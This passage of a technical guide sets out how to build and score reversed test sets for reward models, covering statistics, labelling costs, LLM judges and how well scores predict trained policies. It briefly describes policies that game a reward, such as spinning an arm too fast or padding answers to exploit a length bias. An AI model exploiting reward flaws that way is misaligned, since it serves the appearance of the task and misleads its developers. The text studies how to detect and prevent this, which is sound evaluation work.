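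Even weak correlations can cause serious failures. In the reaching task, joint speed was only slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data. But the policy learned to spin the arm much faster than in any training example, and the small bonus for speed grew large enough to outweigh the reward for reaching the target.

Detecting a planted cue is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good test. A length-reversed test that detects a bias planted at 95% but not one planted at 65% needs more or better pairs before anyone relies on it. Detecting both would validate the test only for length, so a developer would need a separate control for flattery.

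## Scoring by group, sample size and the decision to deploy

A reversed test that passes these checks produces a list of right and wrong judgements. To decide whether to use a reward model, a developer has to summarise that list without letting good results on one group hide poor results on another, and has to know how much chance could have changed the result.

### Worst-group accuracy

The usual way to summarize scores by group comes from research on image and text classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Each combination of bird type and background is a group, and the smallest of the four, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the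 4,795 training images.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group g the model finds hardest:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of accuracy(g)

The researchers also used this idea in training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss on the worst group:

R(θ) = max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

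Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for its loss on one example. The table shows how ordinary training did on three datasets.

| Dataset | Label and misleading feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird, background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Hair colour, gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% |

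These scores are dated, since they come from ResNet50 and BERT, but the arithmetic behind the gap hasn't changed. The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training set, so a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would still have an average accuracy of 98.8%.

Group DRO helped little at first, because the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly and no group performed badly enough in training to improve. With strong regularisation, which prevents such a close fit, it reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 63.7% for tuned ordinary training. Its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% compared with 97.0%.

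The Waterbirds test set divides each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds, and a reversed test should do the same. Judging by the standard deviation that Sagawa and colleagues report, the set has about 640 waterbirds on land, enough for a margin of error just under 4 points. If only 5% of its waterbirds had been on land, as in the training set, there would have been about 64, and the margin would have been about 12 points.

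*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) extended this kind of scoring to natural shifts, such as those between hospitals, countries or the users of a website. In CivilComments, one of its ten datasets, models classify online comments as toxic or not. The groups combine the label with mentions of eight demographic identities. An ordinary model averaged 92.2% but scored 56.0% on the worst group. Across repeated training runs, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for the average and 3.6 for the worst-group score, so a good worst-group score in one run is weak evidence that the next run will also score well. Developers should therefore test the exact reward model they plan to use.

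WILDS also checks whether the shifted examples are simply harder. Where they can, Koh and colleagues train a second model on a mixture that includes data from the shifted distribution and score both models on the same shifted test. If the second model does well, difficulty can't explain the first one's failure. Clymer and colleagues' elicitation measure is based on the same comparison.

### Four numbers for a reward model

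For a reward model, the groups are the aligned pairs and the reversed pairs. A report should give the model's accuracy on each group, the gap between the two accuracies, and the human ceiling for each group, which is how often careful judges agree with the labels. In this invented example, the ceiling is 93% for aligned pairs and 85% for reversed pairs, a gap of 8 points.

| Reward model | Aligned accuracy | Reversed accuracy | Gap |
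|---|---|---|---|
| Follows length | 95% | 46% | 49 points |
| Weak | 63% | 61% | 2 points |
| Overcorrected | 58% | 90% | −32 points |
| Sound | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| People | 93% | 85% | 8 points |

The model that follows length ranks first on aligned accuracy, the overcorrected model on reversed accuracy, and the weak model on the size of the gap, so none of these measures alone would select the sound model. The sound model has the highest worst-group accuracy. Its 80% is only 5 points below the human ceiling, and without that comparison, errors on one pair in five would look like a failure.

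The best gap here isn't zero, because wrong labels tend to be more common in the reversed group and even careful judges score lower there. The overcorrected model scores higher than people on reversed pairs because it chooses the shorter response, which matches the label even when the label is wrong. A score well above the human ceiling is therefore a warning sign of overcorrection.

### How far chance can move a score

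Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If a reward model gets a share p of n independent pairs right, the standard error and the 95% interval are

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n), interval = p ± 1.96 × SE

| Pairs in the group | Accuracy near 50% | Accuracy near 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±7.8 points |
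| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±3.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±2.5 points |

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many pairs. The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that gets all 100 pairs right gets an interval of zero width, although a model with a true error rate of 3% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. A Wilson interval, which most statistics packages offer, avoids this problem.

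On the 1,000 pairs of Arena-StyleConflict, InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 50.7%, with a confidence interval of 47.6% to 53.8%, so its result is compatible with guessing. RM-Mistral-7B scored 20.3%, with an interval of 17.8% to 22.8%, far below chance. These intervals cover only the random variation in which pairs entered the test. They don't account for wrong labels, which a larger sample won't fix.

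**Pairs that share a prompt.** The formula assumes that every pair is new evidence, but three versions of one answer often succeed or fail together. Let s be 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, and let s̄ be the mean. Miller's correction adds the products of deviations for different pairs i and j within the same cluster c:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

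In a reversed test, all the pairs built from one prompt form a cluster. RM-Bench's 129 chat prompts give 387 hard pairs, three per prompt. Near 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±5.0 points if the pairs are independent, and ±8.6 points if the reward model always gets all three pairs from a prompt right or all three wrong. In Miller's data, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, where many questions share a passage.

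*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) solves the same problem by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites an estimate by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Software for these calculations includes *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

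**Two models on the same pairs.** Separate intervals waste information when both models judge the same pairs, because both tend to find the same ones hard. The comparison should use the differences pair by pair. If the new model corrects b of the old model's errors and makes c new ones, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

As a baseline for BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the five reward models on pairs with controlled changes to particular attributes. InternLM2-7B-Reward fell from 50.7% to 48.2% on Arena-StyleConflict, a net loss of 25 pairs. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a change of −2.5 ± 4.4 points, a range that includes zero. If fine-tuning had corrected 25 judgements and spoiled 50, the paired interval would be −2.5 ± 1.7, a clear loss. If it had corrected 100 and spoiled 125, the paired interval would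 be −2.5 ± 2.9, which still includes zero. Published accuracies don't show how many judgements changed in each direction, so developers should save the result for every pair.

LLM judges add more noise, since the same judge can give different verdicts on the same pair. Miller suggests averaging several runs. In an example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, averaging two runs cuts the variance of the score by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but further runs can't bring the reduction above two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the judge's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

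### The lowest of many scores is too low

A developer who tests five features in four domains has 40 groups, and one of them will score badly by bad luck. Suppose that a reward model's true accuracy is 80% in every group. The lowest observed score will average about 80% − d × SE, where d depends on the number of groups (0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty):

| Number of groups | Expected minimum, 100 pairs each | Expected minimum, 1,000 pairs each |
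|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| 10 | 73.8% | 78.1% |
| 50 | 71.0% | 77.2% |

With ten groups of 100 pairs, the developer would typically report a worst group near 74% even though all the groups are equally hard. The bias is small when one group is much harder than the rest, because that group then scores lowest every time.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that sampling noise inflates several common measures of difference between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups. The ordinary bootstrap, which recalculates a measure on many resampled copies of the data, doesn't correct this. Resampling adds a second layer of noise, so the intervals centre on a value that is too high.

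They recommend measuring the variance between groups, because its bias has a simple form:

E[observed variance] = true variance + average of SE² over the groups

In the ten-group example, each standard error is 4 points, so the observed variance should average 16 even though the true variance is zero. Subtracting 16 corrects the estimate, and the "double-corrected" version also removes the noise that the bootstrap adds. On a standard income dataset, uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

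The signed gap between aligned and reversed accuracy needs no such correction, but the absolute gap does. With 100 pairs in each group and a true accuracy of 80% in both, the absolute gap would average 4.5 points, even though the true gap is zero.

WILDS uses a simpler check that works for any summary statistic. One of its datasets contains reviews by hundreds of Amazon customers, with 75 test reviews each. Koh and colleagues score models by their accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which is less sensitive to a single unusually low score than the minimum is. One model averaged 71.9% accuracy but scored 53.8% at that percentile. They calculated that it would have scored 65.4% there by chance alone if it were equally accurate for everyone, so about 6 of the 18 points between the average and the 10th percentile could be noise. A developer can run the same simulation for a reversed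 test to see how low the worst group would score by chance.

Collecting new pairs for the lowest-scoring group and scoring it again is the most reliable way to tell whether its low score was due to chance. If it was, the new score will usually be higher.

Testing every group separately for a significant fault also raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which guards against false alarms but misses real faults. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth is no greater than 0.05 × k/L, and flags the first k groups. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.20 and 0.60, Bonferroni would flag one group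 and Benjamini-Hochberg three.

### Reward Auditor

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, apply this kind of testing to reward models. They ask whether a change to the text lowers a model's confidence in the better response, even if its choice stays the same. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins. Call it M before the change and M′ after it. The null hypothesis is that M and M′ have the same distribution, and the alternative is that M tends to be higher. The method then has four steps:

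1. For each of N pairs, compute the difference ΔM = M − M′.
2. Compute the effect size, e = mean(ΔM) / sd(ΔM), and the test statistic, t = e × √N.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random, recompute t, and repeat B times. If the change had no effect, positive and negative differences would be equally likely, so the flipped data show what chance can produce.
4. Count the c repetitions in which t is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

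A model fails if the p-value is below the chosen level and the effect size exceeds a margin set in advance. The test uses sign flips because the differences are often far from normally distributed, and an ordinary t-test assumes normality.

To correct for multiple tests, Zang and colleagues change the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold to α × k / (L × w), where α is the target false alarm rate and w is the estimated probability that a given change has no effect. Changes that seem likely to matter get a smaller w, so their threshold is easier to meet.

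One study tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench with ten changes. Five affect the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affect the responses, such as synonyms, added length or translation. The paper reports that 21 models failed on both kinds of change in the chat domain, but its results table shows a significant drop on both kinds for only 15. Seven dropped significantly on changes to the responses only, and four on neither kind. Translation lowered confidence significantly in 22 models and synonyms in 20, but added length did so in only four. Drops were much rarer on maths and code.

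The result for length doesn't show that the other 22 models are free of length bias. The paper defines each change as applying to the whole pair, so lengthening both responses doesn't necessarily give either an advantage. A developer could test for a confounder by keeping the statistic but comparing each model's confidence on matched and reversed versions of the same pair.

Effect size also does not show whether the model's choices changed. If confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.94 on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.02, the effect size would be 0.5, larger than most of those for chat, yet the model might not change a single choice. Some drops may also be justified. In the paper's example of added length, the original answer correctly concludes that the 23rd of a month is a Tuesday, but the longer version concludes that it is a Wednesday.

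Zang and colleagues argue that their measure is more useful than the change in accuracy. Across ten reward models, their measure had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the performance of policies trained under similar disturbances, compared with −0.26 for the change in accuracy. But they had picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out the models in between tends to strengthen a correlation.

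### Setting thresholds and acting on them

A team should write down its thresholds before it sees any scores, or it will be tempted to set them wherever its preferred model passes. For a length test, the rule might be:

- **Accuracy:** no more than 10 points below the human ceiling on either group.
- **Gap:** within 10 points of the human gap, in either direction.
- **Current model:** no more than 3 points worse than the reward model now in use, on either group.

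The numbers are illustrative, and there is limited evidence on how well any threshold predicts a trained policy's behaviour. A team planning a long reinforcement learning run has reason to set stricter thresholds than a team using the reward model to choose among four samples.

The whole 95% interval should meet each requirement. Otherwise a small test would make a model easier to approve, because faults are rarely significant when the interval is wide. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, which similarly check whether a difference lies within set bounds, and takes them from a method by Kaplan that fixed its bounds in advance. With 100 pairs in each group and accuracy near 80%, the interval for the gap is ±11 points, so even a model whose gap exactly matched the human one couldn't pass. With 400 pairs, the interval is ±5.5 points.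 The human figures are also uncertain, by about 7 points for a ceiling of 85% measured on 100 pairs, so people and models should judge the same pairs where possible.

Comparing the candidate with the current model takes fewer pairs if both models score the same ones. If they disagree on 15% of pairs, 640 pairs per group give an interval of about ±3 points. A candidate that beats the current model but misses the other thresholds may still be a sensible replacement, but beating a badly biased model isn't a reason to start a new training run.

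When a model fails, its accuracy on pairs matched for the feature helps to show why. High accuracy on these pairs means the model can identify the better answer but gives the feature more weight when the two conflict, as the older Skywork model did on RM-Bench's chat questions. The same model scored near chance on matched pairs in code, which means it was weak at judging code regardless of the feature.

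A reward model that follows the confounder shouldn't guide training until the team has repaired it, because a policy can raise its score by producing more of the confounding feature. The repair should target that dependence, for instance by adding reversed pairs to the training data. The team then needs to check accuracy on aligned pairs for signs of overcorrection.

A model that is weak on every group needs better training data for the task or a stronger underlying language model. Removing a bias it barely has would help little. In the meantime, the team could use the model only in domains where it scores well, or replace it with unit tests or human review where it doesn't. If the interval crosses a threshold, the team can't tell whether the model passes and should collect more pairs.

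A team that tests repeatedly needs one set of pairs for choosing among repairs and another, unseen set for the final decision. If a team tests ten repairs on the same 100 pairs, and the repairs each have a true accuracy of 80% and unrelated errors, the best will score about 86%.

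## What a reversed test set costs for open-ended tasks

A team whose results are too uncertain needs more pairs, and on open-ended tasks each pair costs money. The team has to pay for finding features, producing pairs, labelling them, validating the result with people, and renewing the test as models change. Language models can do most of the first two for cents per pair. Labelling makes up most of the cost because, without an answer key, several people have to read both versions and choose between them.

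### Why open-ended labels need several judges

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other only 56% of the time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people checking whether a response broke one specific rule agreed 88.9% of the time.

If judges err independently, as in the earlier estimate from repeated votes, 56% agreement on the persuasion question implies that each judge is right 67% of the time, and 88.9% agreement on the specific question implies 94%. On the persuasion question, a majority of three judges would be right 75% of the time and a majority of fifteen 92%, which is still below a single judge on the specific question. If two arguments are equally persuasive, no number of judges will produce a correct label, and the pair should be dropped.

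Narrower questions can therefore save a lot of money. To label a padded answer, a team could ask whether the longer version contains anything useful to the user that the shorter one lacks. The team still has to decide whether that is enough to determine which response is better.

### Published costs

The closest precedent is the human study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. For each of five features, they collected three judgements on each of 100 rewritten pairs, or 1,500 in total. Workers on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, made 1,200 of these for $1.00 each. This worked out to $15 an hour, so each judgement took about four minutes, including a written reason. The researchers made the other 300, on vagueness, themselves because many of the questions required specialist knowledge.

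The paid judgements cost $1,200 before any platform fees. Removing ties and split votes left 360 of the 400 pairs, at $3.33 each. A reversed pair costs more, because people sometimes prefer the version with more of the feature:

| Feature | Pairs judged | Reversed pairs, approximately | Cost per reversed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 100 | 72 | $4.20 |
| Length | 100 | 59 | $5.10 |
| Sycophancy | 100 | 42 | $7.10 |
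| Structure | 100 | 10 | $30 |

A team that needs 200 reversed pairs for structure would have to pay for about 2,000 rewritten pairs. The other clearly labelled pairs can go into the aligned group, so the money spent on them isn't wasted.

Hand editing looks cheaper, partly because Kaushik and colleagues, who produced the best-known example, paid workers less. They paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, for a total of $10,778, or 94 cents for each of the 11,504 edited examples they kept. Revising a film review took about five minutes, so workers earned about $7.80 an hour. At $15 an hour, the same revision would cost $1.25. The total also excludes the researchers' own time, including the four weeks they spent inspecting the revised reviews.

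Gardner and colleagues used experts because they thought it would be hard to explain to crowd workers what each dataset was meant to test. They estimate that most contrast sets would take 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 examples. The hours they report for individual datasets, which include checking, vary more:

| Dataset | Edited examples | Hours | Minutes per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, numbers and order in a passage | 947 | 16 | 1.0 |
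| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 646 | 12 | 1.1 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 339 | 16 | 2.8 |
| Quoref, who or what a phrase refers to | 700 | 35 | 3.0 |
| MATRES, order of events in news articles | 401 | 25 | 3.7 |
| ROPES, applying background knowledge | 974 | 65 | 4.0 |
| IMDb, film reviews | 588 | 70 | 7.1 |

Film reviews probably took a long time to edit because they are long. Grammar examples took even longer, at 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences could be edited as required and still sound natural. The film reviews are the best guide for editing chatbot responses, which also tend to run to several paragraphs.

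For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) reduced about 3,000 prompts to 1,865 and matched the checks to the type of task. For example, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, and programs tested whether responses followed precise instructions. People also checked every example in four of the six domains, 895 in all. The paper's main account of the construction doesn't report their hours or pay. At two minutes per example, the human checks would take about 30 hours, and probably longer because each example has at least four responses. Malik and colleagues chose tests of accuracy over preference labels, which they consider subjective, so even this large project avoided the most expensive kind of label.

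Clymer and colleagues relied more heavily on generated data. ChatGPT wrote 24 of their 68 datasets in full, with GPT-4 as a filter, and 33 more mix generated and existing text. An undergraduate checked 164 examples from seven datasets and agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average. They don't report how long this took, but at two minutes per example it would have taken under six hours.

The 93.8% average combines near-perfect agreement on six datasets, where the student matched 140 of 141 labels, with much lower agreement on the seventh, where it matched only 14 of 23 (61%). The task in the seventh was to pick which of two comments on a Reddit debating forum had received more upvotes. The first six mostly pair a good response with one written to be bad, so high agreement on them is weak evidence about pairs in which both answers are acceptable. The upvote dataset is closer to the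 open-ended case, but 23 examples are too few for a precise estimate.

### A budget for five features

Suppose a team wants 400 pairs for each of five features, with three judgements per pair. That makes 6,000 judgements, or 200 hours at two minutes each.

The budget's model prices are based on *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which compared ways of reducing bias in LLM judges. The strongest method used two calls to judge each pair and cost between about $0.001 and $0.015 per pair with 2025 models. The table assumes $0.015 per call, to leave room for longer outputs and more expensive models, and $15 an hour for human judges.

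| Part | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding features | A model labels 2,500 training pairs, one call each | $38 |
| Producing pairs | Two rewrites and one check for each of 3,000 candidates | $135 |
| Labels | 6,000 judgements, 200 hours | $3,000 |
| Human validation | New judges rate 100 pairs per feature once, 17 hours | $250 |
| Total for the first version | | $3,423 |

The 3,000 candidates allow for a third failing the check, as happened in JudgeBiasBench. Labels account for 88% of the total cost. If model prices were ten times higher, the first two rows would come to $1,725, still well below the cost of labels. The table leaves out the developers' own time, which could cost more than everything in it but grows much less than the listed costs as the team adds pairs.

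Two minutes is probably too optimistic, since Bharadwaj and colleagues paid for four minutes. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The expert rate of $75 an hour is illustrative.

| Version of the budget | Judgements | Minutes each | Hours | Judges' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,000 | 2 | 200 | $3,000 |
| Slower judgements | 6,000 | 4 | 400 | $6,000 |
| Long responses | 6,000 | 10 | 1,000 | $15,000 |
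| Experts at $75 an hour | 6,000 | 4 | 400 | $30,000 |
| Original plus every combination of two features | 18,000 | 2 | 600 | $9,000 |

Five features form ten combinations of two, so testing each combination with 400 pairs adds 4,000 pairs to the test set. Ten features would form 45 combinations, so testing all of them soon becomes impractical. A team should start with features that often occur together in its training data, such as length and formatting.

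The team can save judgements by using a third judge only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the majority when they agree. If the first two judges agree on 75% of items, this cuts the total from 6,000 judgements to 4,500. If they agree on 56%, it cuts the total to 4,880. The team loses only the ability to tell unanimous votes from two-to-one votes.

Some teams will need a second, unseen test set for the final decision, which would roughly double the cost of everything except finding the features.

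### Comparing the four methods

The costs below assume three judgements per pair at $1.00 each, except where an existing vote or an answer key supplies the label.

| Method | Cost per usable pair | Label reliability | Control over other features | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting from existing votes | Near zero, or $3 to $4 with relabelling | Low without relabelling, especially in the reversed group | Low | High |
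| Editing by hand | About $3.25 to $4.80 | High if the edit adds a clear error | High | Medium, since edits can leave traces |
| Rewriting with a language model | About $4 to $7 per reversed pair for most features, $30 for structure | Medium, depending on how far judges agree | Medium, since rewrites change other things too | Medium |
| Crossing correctness with style | Cents, if an answer key exists | High | Medium to high | High for checkable tasks, but unavailable for most open-ended ones |

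For open-ended tasks, the first three methods cost about the same for most features once people have labelled the pairs, so a team can choose among them mainly on control and realism. A sensible mix would use relabelled real pairs to show whether the problem arises in ordinary use, and edited or rewritten pairs to show which feature causes it.

### Language models as labellers

Replacing the judges with a language model would save far more. At Soumik's prices, labelling all 2,000 pairs would cost between $2 and $30. But the model may share the bias under test.

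Soumik compared five LLM judges with human labels on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. With a plain prompt, the judges matched the human label 58% to 66% of the time. The best combination of model and method reached 71%. Ties counted as a separate verdict, so random guessing would score below 50%.

Newer models may agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared human and model preferences between research ideas in 150 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict as people 64% and 65% of the time, while people matched each other 44% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved ties. A model and a person chose opposite ideas in 7% to 10% of cases, compared with 10% for two people. On the specific questions in *EUDAIMONIA*, a model matched people 86.7% of the time, and people matched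 each other 88.9% of the time.

The two models in *Distill, Debate, Discover* agreed with each other 82% of the time, much more often than either agreed with people. Models may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

A judge that agrees with people often on average can also have the bias that a reversed test needs to avoid. Soumik tested five judges on 30 pairs, each with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. Two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human choices would have given about 13 reversed pairs, but those four judges' choices would have given between one and eight. The pairs lost from the reversed group would be labeled as aligned, and a reward model with the same bias would get credit for choosing Markdown on them. The sample is small, but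 one of the four judges was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71% agreement on MT-Bench.

The direction of the bias can also differ between models. When Soumik padded answers without adding new facts, Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 12 points. Two teams could therefore build the same length test, label it with different models and reach different conclusions about the same reward model.

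Better prompts help only partly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for Markdown from 68 points to 49. Another common remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. On LLMBar, where one response is clearly better, this lowered accuracy for all five judges, by up to 11 points, because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

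Before relying on a model's labels, a team should have people judge a random sample of them. For each feature, the sample could include 50 pairs where the model chose the response with more of the feature and 50 where it chose the one with less. The model's labels are usable for that feature if, in both halves, people agree with them about as often as they agree with each other. With three judges per pair, five features would require 1,500 judgements, a quarter of the original number. The margin of error for 50 pairs is about 11 points at 80% agreement, so this check would catch a strong bias but could miss a mild one. The sample must include pairs on which several models agree, because a bias they share would otherwise go unnoticed.

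### Leakage and renewal

Using a public test set saves even more, but the set may already be in the training data. Before training BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues removed Skywork examples that matched a prompt in their three test sets or shared 13 consecutive words with them. This cut the data by 13%, from 77,004 examples to 66,850. Open reward models trained on Skywork data may therefore have seen some of the test material. A matching prompt doesn't necessarily reveal which response is better, and some matches may be stock phrases, but matching exact words also misses paraphrases and translations.

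If a developer trains on the test pairs, the reward model can memorise the answers and keep its bias. Malik and colleagues reduced the risk of overlap by taking about 70% of their prompts from unreleased user conversations and checking them against twenty common evaluations. Publishing the benchmark removes the protection of using unreleased prompts. A team that uses its own test to approve reward models should keep the pairs private and run a similar overlap check on each new training set.

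Even a private test goes out of date, because its responses come from older models. A new policy may write longer answers, format them differently or have habits that nobody had listed. Replacing a fifth of the pairs each year would take 1,200 judgements, or 40 hours at two minutes each and 80 hours at four. A change in the policy's underlying language model is a better reason to renew the test than the passing of a year, because the responses the reward model scores may then change all at once.

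The team should keep some old pairs and run the current reward model on both the old and new pairs. Otherwise, the team could mistake a harder batch of pairs for a worse reward model.

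## How well test scores predict the behaviour of trained models

A reversed test is worth its cost only if its scores help a team predict the policy it will later select or train with the reward model. A team might want to predict:

- which of several reward models will produce the best policy
- how good the policy will be overall, and whether training will improve it at all
- whether a particular bias, such as needless length, will appear in its answers

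Reversed tests are mainly meant to predict bias, but most published studies use ordinary accuracy to predict rankings or overall quality. The most direct evidence about bias comes from one reward model, compared before and after an edit.

### Ordinary accuracy and policy quality

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn played the part of the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings. The researchers then optimised a policy against each reward model and calculated how much of the possible improvement the substitute achieved:

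ratio = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

Here J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the substitute and π* is the policy optimised against the true reward. If optimising against the true reward would have raised J from 1.0 to 3.0, and optimising against the substitute raised it to 2.5, the ratio is 0.75.

The table relates a substitute's accuracy on RewardBench to this ratio. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, was run without a KL penalty.

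| | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the policy from the most accurate reward model | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A policy that always ranked second would have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5, so the most accurate reward model tended to produce a good policy but often not the best one. Wen and colleagues call the relationship between accuracy and policy quality weak. The correlations are moderate by most standards, but reward models of similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

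They also work out what to expect if a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise. Let both be normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_r for the true reward and σ for the noise. Then

accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ/σ_r)/π

real share of any gain in score = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

At 75% accuracy, the noise is as large as the signal, and half of any gain in score is real. At 80%, about 65% is real. If errors worked this way, a team could tell from accuracy alone how much to trust a rising score.

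Some measured results were outliers that don't fit the formula. Heavy best-of-N selection did almost no damage when one reward model served as the true reward, but with another in that role, true reward eventually fell for nearly every substitute reward model. A confounder breaks the assumption of independent noise because the error grows with a feature the policy can produce more of.

The choice of test pairs also affected the correlations. For PPO, accuracy was more predictive when the better response ranked near the top and the worse one in the middle. For best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor responses worked better. A team planning reinforcement learning should therefore include reversed pairs in which the worse response is still decent. Taking the test responses from the policy's own starting model didn't consistently help. The resulting rank correlation was slightly higher than RewardBench's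 for PPO (0.65 against 0.61) but lower for best-of-N (0.64 against 0.75).

### Nine reward models judged by human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies. They used each of nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and another drawn from the rest of its ranking became the rejected answer. The researchers trained on these pairs with DPO and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where the policies and three unmodified models received 12,190 votes over six days.

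The starting model's rating was 1178. The nine policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with margins of error of about 10 points. Four of the policies scored between 1172 and 1176, so training them against a well-regarded reward model brought no visible improvement. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings.

The study's own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, did better, with a correlation of up to 0.77. Its best single predictor was pairwise accuracy on human votes. Measures of whether a reward model ranked whole language models in the right order had almost no predictive value.

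They also tested whether a reward model's weakest results predict human ratings better than its average does. They standardised scores across six categories of prompt, including hard prompts, coding and mathematics, and summarised each reward model by different quantiles of its six scores. For nearly every measure, lower quantiles predicted the human ratings better, and accuracy reached a correlation of 0.80. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

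This is some indirect support for reporting worst-group accuracy, because the groups were types of prompt rather than aligned and reversed pairs. With nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96, so we can't conclude from this study that 0.80 is a real improvement on 0.77.

Human votes are also an imperfect measure of success because voters may like the same superficial features that the reward model scores highly. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, their correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while their correlations with accuracy on checkable answers stayed the same. Some of the human-vote test's predictive power therefore probably came from shared preferences about style. A study of bias has to measure the bias separately, because a policy that pads its answers could still win votes.

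### Best-of-N is easier to predict than reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on a much larger collection of reward models. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best answer. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got more of the 16 answers right, which left less for a reward model to distinguish. The correlation could therefore be lower for a team that samples from a stronger language model.

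For reinforcement learning, RewardBench 2 ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Nine of the reward models came from the same family of language models as the policy, had training prompts similar to those used in PPO, and had no deliberate faults. They scored from 50 to 69 on the benchmark, yet all nine policies finished between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, from 69 to 73, but their policies reached only 54.5 to 56.4. Two more reward models, trained on Skywork data alone, produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5.

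The researchers deliberately made the last three reward models bad by training them on flipped preferences. The published results also include RM-Bench scores, so they can be used to test how well RM-Bench predicts the behaviour of trained models. The correlations below are calculated from those results.

| Benchmark and use | All 17 reward models | Without the three bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, best-of-N | 0.91 | 0.65 |
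| RM-Bench, best-of-N | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2, PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench, PPO | 0.85 | −0.72 |

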